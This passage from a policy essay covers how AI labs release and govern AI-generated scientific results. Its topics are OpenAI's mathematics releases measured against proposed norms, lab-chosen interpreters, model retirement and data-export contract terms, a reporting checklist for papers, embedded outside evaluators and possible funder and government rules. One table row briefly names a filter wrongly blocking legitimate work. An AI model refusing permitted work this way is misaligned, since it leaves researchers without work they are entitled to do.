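| Release results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing that it had them | Met |
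| Cite earlier ideas | Promised better citations in future releases | Partly met |
| Write readable papers | Published papers that specialists mostly found impenetrable | Unmet |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository | Unmet |
| Record later changes | Kept earlier versions online | Met |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | Unmet |
| Publish prompts and reasoning summaries | Did so for ten results | Partly met |
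| Give time and cost | Estimated computing in hours of ChatGPT Pro | Partly met |
| Formalise proofs | Supplied some Lean code for about 45% of manuscripts | Partly met |
| Count failures | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted problems | Partly met |

The ten reasoning summaries cover less than 3% of the 372 groups of results. The count of failures is more useful, but a single total mixes famous conjectures with easier problems, so it doesn't show how often the model solves hard ones.

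OpenAI could have spent an extra hour of ChatGPT Pro on each of the 722 manuscripts for a first attempt at a readable version. That would have added only about 6% to the roughly 12,000 hours that the problems probably took. Somebody would still have had to check that the rewriting introduced no mistakes, and OpenAI could fairly say that a week was too short to polish so many manuscripts and that AGMAI had also asked for speed.

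Outsiders have started doing some of this work instead. *What the Machine Invented* covers 38 groups of results and lists, for each group, earlier ideas that the proofs resemble or use. It describes its judgements of novelty as provisional. AGMAI had wanted the lab to search for such earlier ideas before release.

Nobody, including AGMAI, can make a lab follow these norms. Academic norms usually work because authors want credit, which journals and hiring committees can refuse. But OpenAI says it doesn't seek academic credit for its internal models' discoveries, according to the Gizmodo article *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026). *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, describes OpenAI as having "no obligation to academic rigour".

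OpenAI benefits from publicity, so journalists may have more influence over it than journals do. A newspaper could ask for the prompts and the number of failures before reporting a breakthrough. A well-run repository could also refuse incomplete submissions. The mathematicians at Harvard CMSA's October summit recommended building connected, curated repositories, and they count repositories for AI-generated results among the field's new ways to publish. A lab could still post its papers on its own site, but readers would have reason to wonder why it hadn't used a repository.

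### Who gets to explain the results

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with AI. The arrangement comes close to AGMAI's idea that labs should fund explanations of their results through existing nonprofit institutions. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the foundation are jointly backing the effort, and that the total includes resources as well as cash. According to Seskir, OpenAI's contribution supports independently administered work on AI-generated results.

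Having two people read each October manuscript would take 30 person-years of work. At $150,000 a year for salary and overheads, that would cost $4.5 million, nearly all of OpenAI's pledge, leaving little for simplifying the proofs or teaching them to students. OpenAI has also released more results since then.

OpenAI organised its other arrangement itself. It asked outside "shepherds", many of whom had done earlier research that the model built on, to form independent working groups on its three discoveries of 26 October. The groups helped decide how to release the results. OpenAI posted the Exponential Time Hypothesis manuscript on GitHub. Pearl reports that the physics group chose to hold back the model's text and write up the result itself.

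AGMAI had objected to this kind of arrangement a day earlier, in a statement titled *Disadvantages of designating mathematicians for AI output releases*. Seskir describes two of its objections. The first, "Denied agency", is that the rest of the field has less say in what happens to a company's results if the company designates the people who interpret them. The second, "Biased selection", is that the company may favour people whose priorities match its own.

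The bias doesn't have to be deliberate. Suppose five experts could explain a result, and two of them have publicly criticised the lab. The lab might simply contact the three it already knows. Those three would read the proof first, recruit students to work on it and write the account that everybody else learns from.

OpenAI had reasons for its choice. Somebody has to read a difficult proof first, and the people whose ideas it uses are often the best qualified. Three weeks earlier, mathematicians had complained when OpenAI released hundreds of papers with nobody ready to explain them. The physics group may well produce a much better paper than the model did. But in the meantime, a physicist outside the group can't check the argument and may not know whether to continue their own work on the problem.

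A lab could keep most of the benefit by giving everyone the raw manuscript at the same time and letting a body such as the Simons Foundation decide whom to pay. The same experts could still organise a group, but without a head start. If a group had a good reason to hold a manuscript back, it could announce a deadline of perhaps three months, after which the lab would publish whatever it had.

### Keeping the supplier replaceable

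Scientists have had a similar problem with publishers. In *Replacing academic journals* (2023), Björn Brembs and colleagues argue that scholars should govern the system that circulates their work and hire companies to provide services within it. A university might pay one company to host papers and another to arrange peer review. If either raised its prices too far, the university could replace it without losing the papers, because the system would use open standards. Universities could pay for this with money they now spend on journals.

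Seskir applies the principle to AI by imagining a shared environment for each research topic, where scientists would work with several AI systems and maintain a common account of what is known in their field. He compares it to a topical journal combined with Zotero (software for organising references), arXiv (an archive of preprints) and Wikipedia. The owner could be a publisher, a scholarly association or university, a public funder or an AI company. He finds direct ownership by an AI company the least attractive option, because the company would control both the strongest models and the place where scientists use them.

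The AI environment is a thought experiment, but journals already separate ownership from service. A research institute in Karlsruhe owns and manages *TATuP*, a journal on technology assessment, and the company oekom publishes it for the institute. The institute could hire another publisher and keep the journal. Seskir would likewise judge an AI environment by whether researchers could continue their collective project after their relationship with the provider ended.

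He suggests that agreements with providers include usable exports and a right to continue the work elsewhere. The disputes and shutdowns of 2026 suggest several more terms.

| Contract term | Problem it would address | Nearest existing practice |
|---|---|---|
| Export of all work in open formats, including comments and history | A product closes and a group loses part of its project | Claude Science keeps code and message history with each figure, while Prism's exports omitted comments |
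| Two years' notice before a snapshot shuts down | Nobody can repeat an experiment | OpenAI promises six months for generally available models, and Anthropic at least 60 days |
| No use of unpublished work by the lab's models or researchers | A supplier competes with its customers | Users can turn off training but can't check that the lab complies |
| A right to an independent audit | Nobody outside can test a lab's denial | None of the researchers in the 2026 disputes had one |
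| Appeal to somebody outside the company | A filter wrongly blocks legitimate work | Anthropic's own staff review complaints |

A right to export files is the easiest term for a lab to accept, but its benefit is limited. The political scientists who labelled speeches with GPT-4 could take their files anywhere, but they would still have to do most of the work of switching. Longer notice would help them more, because they could finish the study before they had to move.

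Some experiments will still matter after any reasonable notice period ends. Buyers of critical software sometimes ask the supplier to leave the source code with a third party, which hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt. An AI lab could similarly leave a retired model with a trusted institution that would run it for people repeating old studies. The lab would worry about theft, since even an old model could reveal how the lab builds new ones. But OpenAI has already put models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so a lab will sometimes let a secure public institution host its closed models.

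A ban on using unpublished work should cover data stripped of names, because in the Navier–Stokes dispute OpenAI couldn't rule out that such data had improved its models. It should also stop the lab's researchers and their agents from searching customers' conversations, and support staff from passing on what a customer is working on. It couldn't reasonably stop a company from acting on gossip heard at a conference, so it wouldn't have prevented the race that the Navier–Stokes rumour started.

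A court can enforce a contract, but a professor with a $20 subscription has to accept the standard one. Universities could get better terms by negotiating together. The University of California stopped subscribing to the publisher Elsevier in 2019 after talks failed, and got a new agreement in 2021 that made its researchers' articles free to read. It could hold out for two years partly because scientists found other ways to get papers. A group of universities would similarly need another model to use if talks with a lab failed. Running a large open-weight model costs about $280,000 a year, which might be worth paying for the bargaining power alone.

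These terms would be strict by the standards of consumer software, but banks already have most of them. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to include audit rights, notice periods and exit plans in their contracts for technology that supports critical functions. Universities have no similar legal requirement, so AI labs can refuse these terms.

### A checklist for papers

Journals and conferences can require better reporting without any lab's agreement. Dong and colleagues, who audited the models used in language research, propose that every paper name the exact snapshot of any closed model it uses, and give the exact variant, number of parameters and any compression for each open-weight model. Authors left out the number of parameters in 19% of mentions of open-weight models.

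For models that run on somebody else's servers, the checklist adds four items:

- **Access.** The authors should name the provider and the route they used, and mention any stored memory, web search or other tools.
- **Retirement.** They should report whether the version still runs, when it is due to shut down and when they checked.
- **A plan for after retirement.** They can release the model's raw answers, name an open-weight substitute and report how it performs, or admit that nobody will be able to repeat the experiment exactly.
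- **Use and cost.** They should give figures such as the number of requests, the amount of text processed and roughly what it cost.

The first item matters because researchers can reach the same model through its maker, a cloud company or a reseller, and the settings and version can differ by route. Dong and colleagues also cite evidence that some services advertise one model and supply another. None of the major conferences in their comparison asks authors to record the route in its checklist.

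The third item is the most useful, and often the cheapest to meet. If the political scientists saved a 2,000-character answer for each of their 50,000 speeches, the file would be about 100 megabytes. A sceptic could then check every label years after GPT-4 was no longer available. A substitute model would also help, because the sceptic couldn't use the saved answers to try a different prompt.

Journals could enforce the checklist by refusing to review a paper until the authors complete it, but Dong and colleagues don't want referees to reject a paper for its answers. They especially worry that referees will look down on groups with small budgets, so they want anyone who requests an experiment on a more expensive model to show that the claim can't be judged without it. They recommend adding these items to the main checklist in language research and revising them regularly. Behavioural scientists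 published a related checklist in 2026, but it is less thorough about what happens after a model is retired.

This would limit the labs' control only indirectly. A lab could still retire a model that thousands of papers depended on, but funders and universities could see which papers those were and where an archive or a longer notice period would help most.

### Inspectors inside the labs

Contracts and checklists don't help much when the evidence is on a lab's own computers. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave outsiders more access, but for safety work rather than scientific disputes.

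Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

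Access like METR's at Anthropic might be broad enough to settle part of a dispute over where an idea came from. In the enzyme case, an inspector could look for signs that Anthropic's biologists had opened the Copenhagen team's conversations, and could read what people had told the 950 agents. OpenAI would probably have to add such a question to an inspector's agreed scope first. At either company, the inspector would need a biologist or mathematician to help judge whether a suggestion had given away the main idea.

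The inspectors and the lab also choose what the inspectors work on, but a scientist with a complaint needs a way to start an inquiry. The lab could agree to preserve its logs as soon as it received a credible complaint, and to let an inspector answer a few narrow questions within about a month, such as whether anybody opened the conversations in question and whether they entered the training data, even in a version without names. The inspector might have to report that nobody can tell whether they entered the training data, but that answer would still be more credible from an outsider than from the company.

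An inspector also depends on employees who feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information, a charge they dispute. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), one of them, Tomek Korbak, says the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

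These arrangements are also voluntary. An AI lab could decline to renew an agreement after a bad report, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiners. A lab would find it harder to end inspections if its contracts with universities named the inspector and gave customers the right to request an inspection.

### What public bodies could require

Funders and governments could turn some of these voluntary terms into rules. The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026), a policy playbook based on discussions among 47 participants from seven countries, covers access to computing, data governance and the trustworthiness of research. It divides decisions among institutions, with universities allocating limited AI resources, funders judging proposals that depend on new models, and journals and research communities deciding what evidence makes AI-assisted work credible. Reviewers who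 hadn't taken part in the discussions checked whether the draft recommendations gave each job to the right institution.

Universities can act now on the Harvard summit's advice about hiring and promotion. Journals could adopt its recommendation that authors take responsibility for their papers' claims even if a computer or an AI model has checked them. The summit's call for mathematicians to guide partnerships with industry is much harder to enforce unless a funder makes it a condition of a grant.

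Funders are probably in the best position to act, because scientists need their money. The US National Institutes of Health has required a plan for managing and sharing data with most research applications since 2023. It could also ask for a page listing the closed models the project depends on, what the group will save and what it will do if a model disappears. This requirement would bind scientists rather than labs, but a lab that retired models at short notice might lose customers who had to write such a plan. The extra paperwork would burden small groups most, so a funder should probably ask for it only when a closed model produces or analyses the project's main data.

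Governments can also set terms when they buy AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office told US agencies to protect themselves against lock-in and to stop suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Those instructions cover what agencies buy for themselves, but many academics get access through free accounts or donated credits, which don't go through the same process. A university could refuse gifts with worse terms than it would accept in a purchase, though few are likely to turn down free access.

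European law already covers part of the problem. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has required cloud companies to help customers move to a rival, and it is due to ban switching charges from January 2027. Where it applies to an AI service, it should help scientists retrieve their files, but it doesn't require anyone to keep an old model running. The Digital Markets Act bars the largest platforms from using their business customers' non-public data to compete with them, a restriction similar to the one Amazon accepted in its settlement with the European Commission. However, it protects companies that reach their own customers through a platform, so it doesn't cover a mathematician who drafts a proof in ChatGPT.

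Competition authorities could seek a similar promise from an AI lab under their general powers if they could show that the lab was dominant. That would be difficult while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same scientists. The process would also be slow. The Commission opened its Amazon investigation in July 2019 and didn't accept the company's promises until December 2022. In that time, a doctoral student whose idea had reached a competing lab might have finished or abandoned their thesis.
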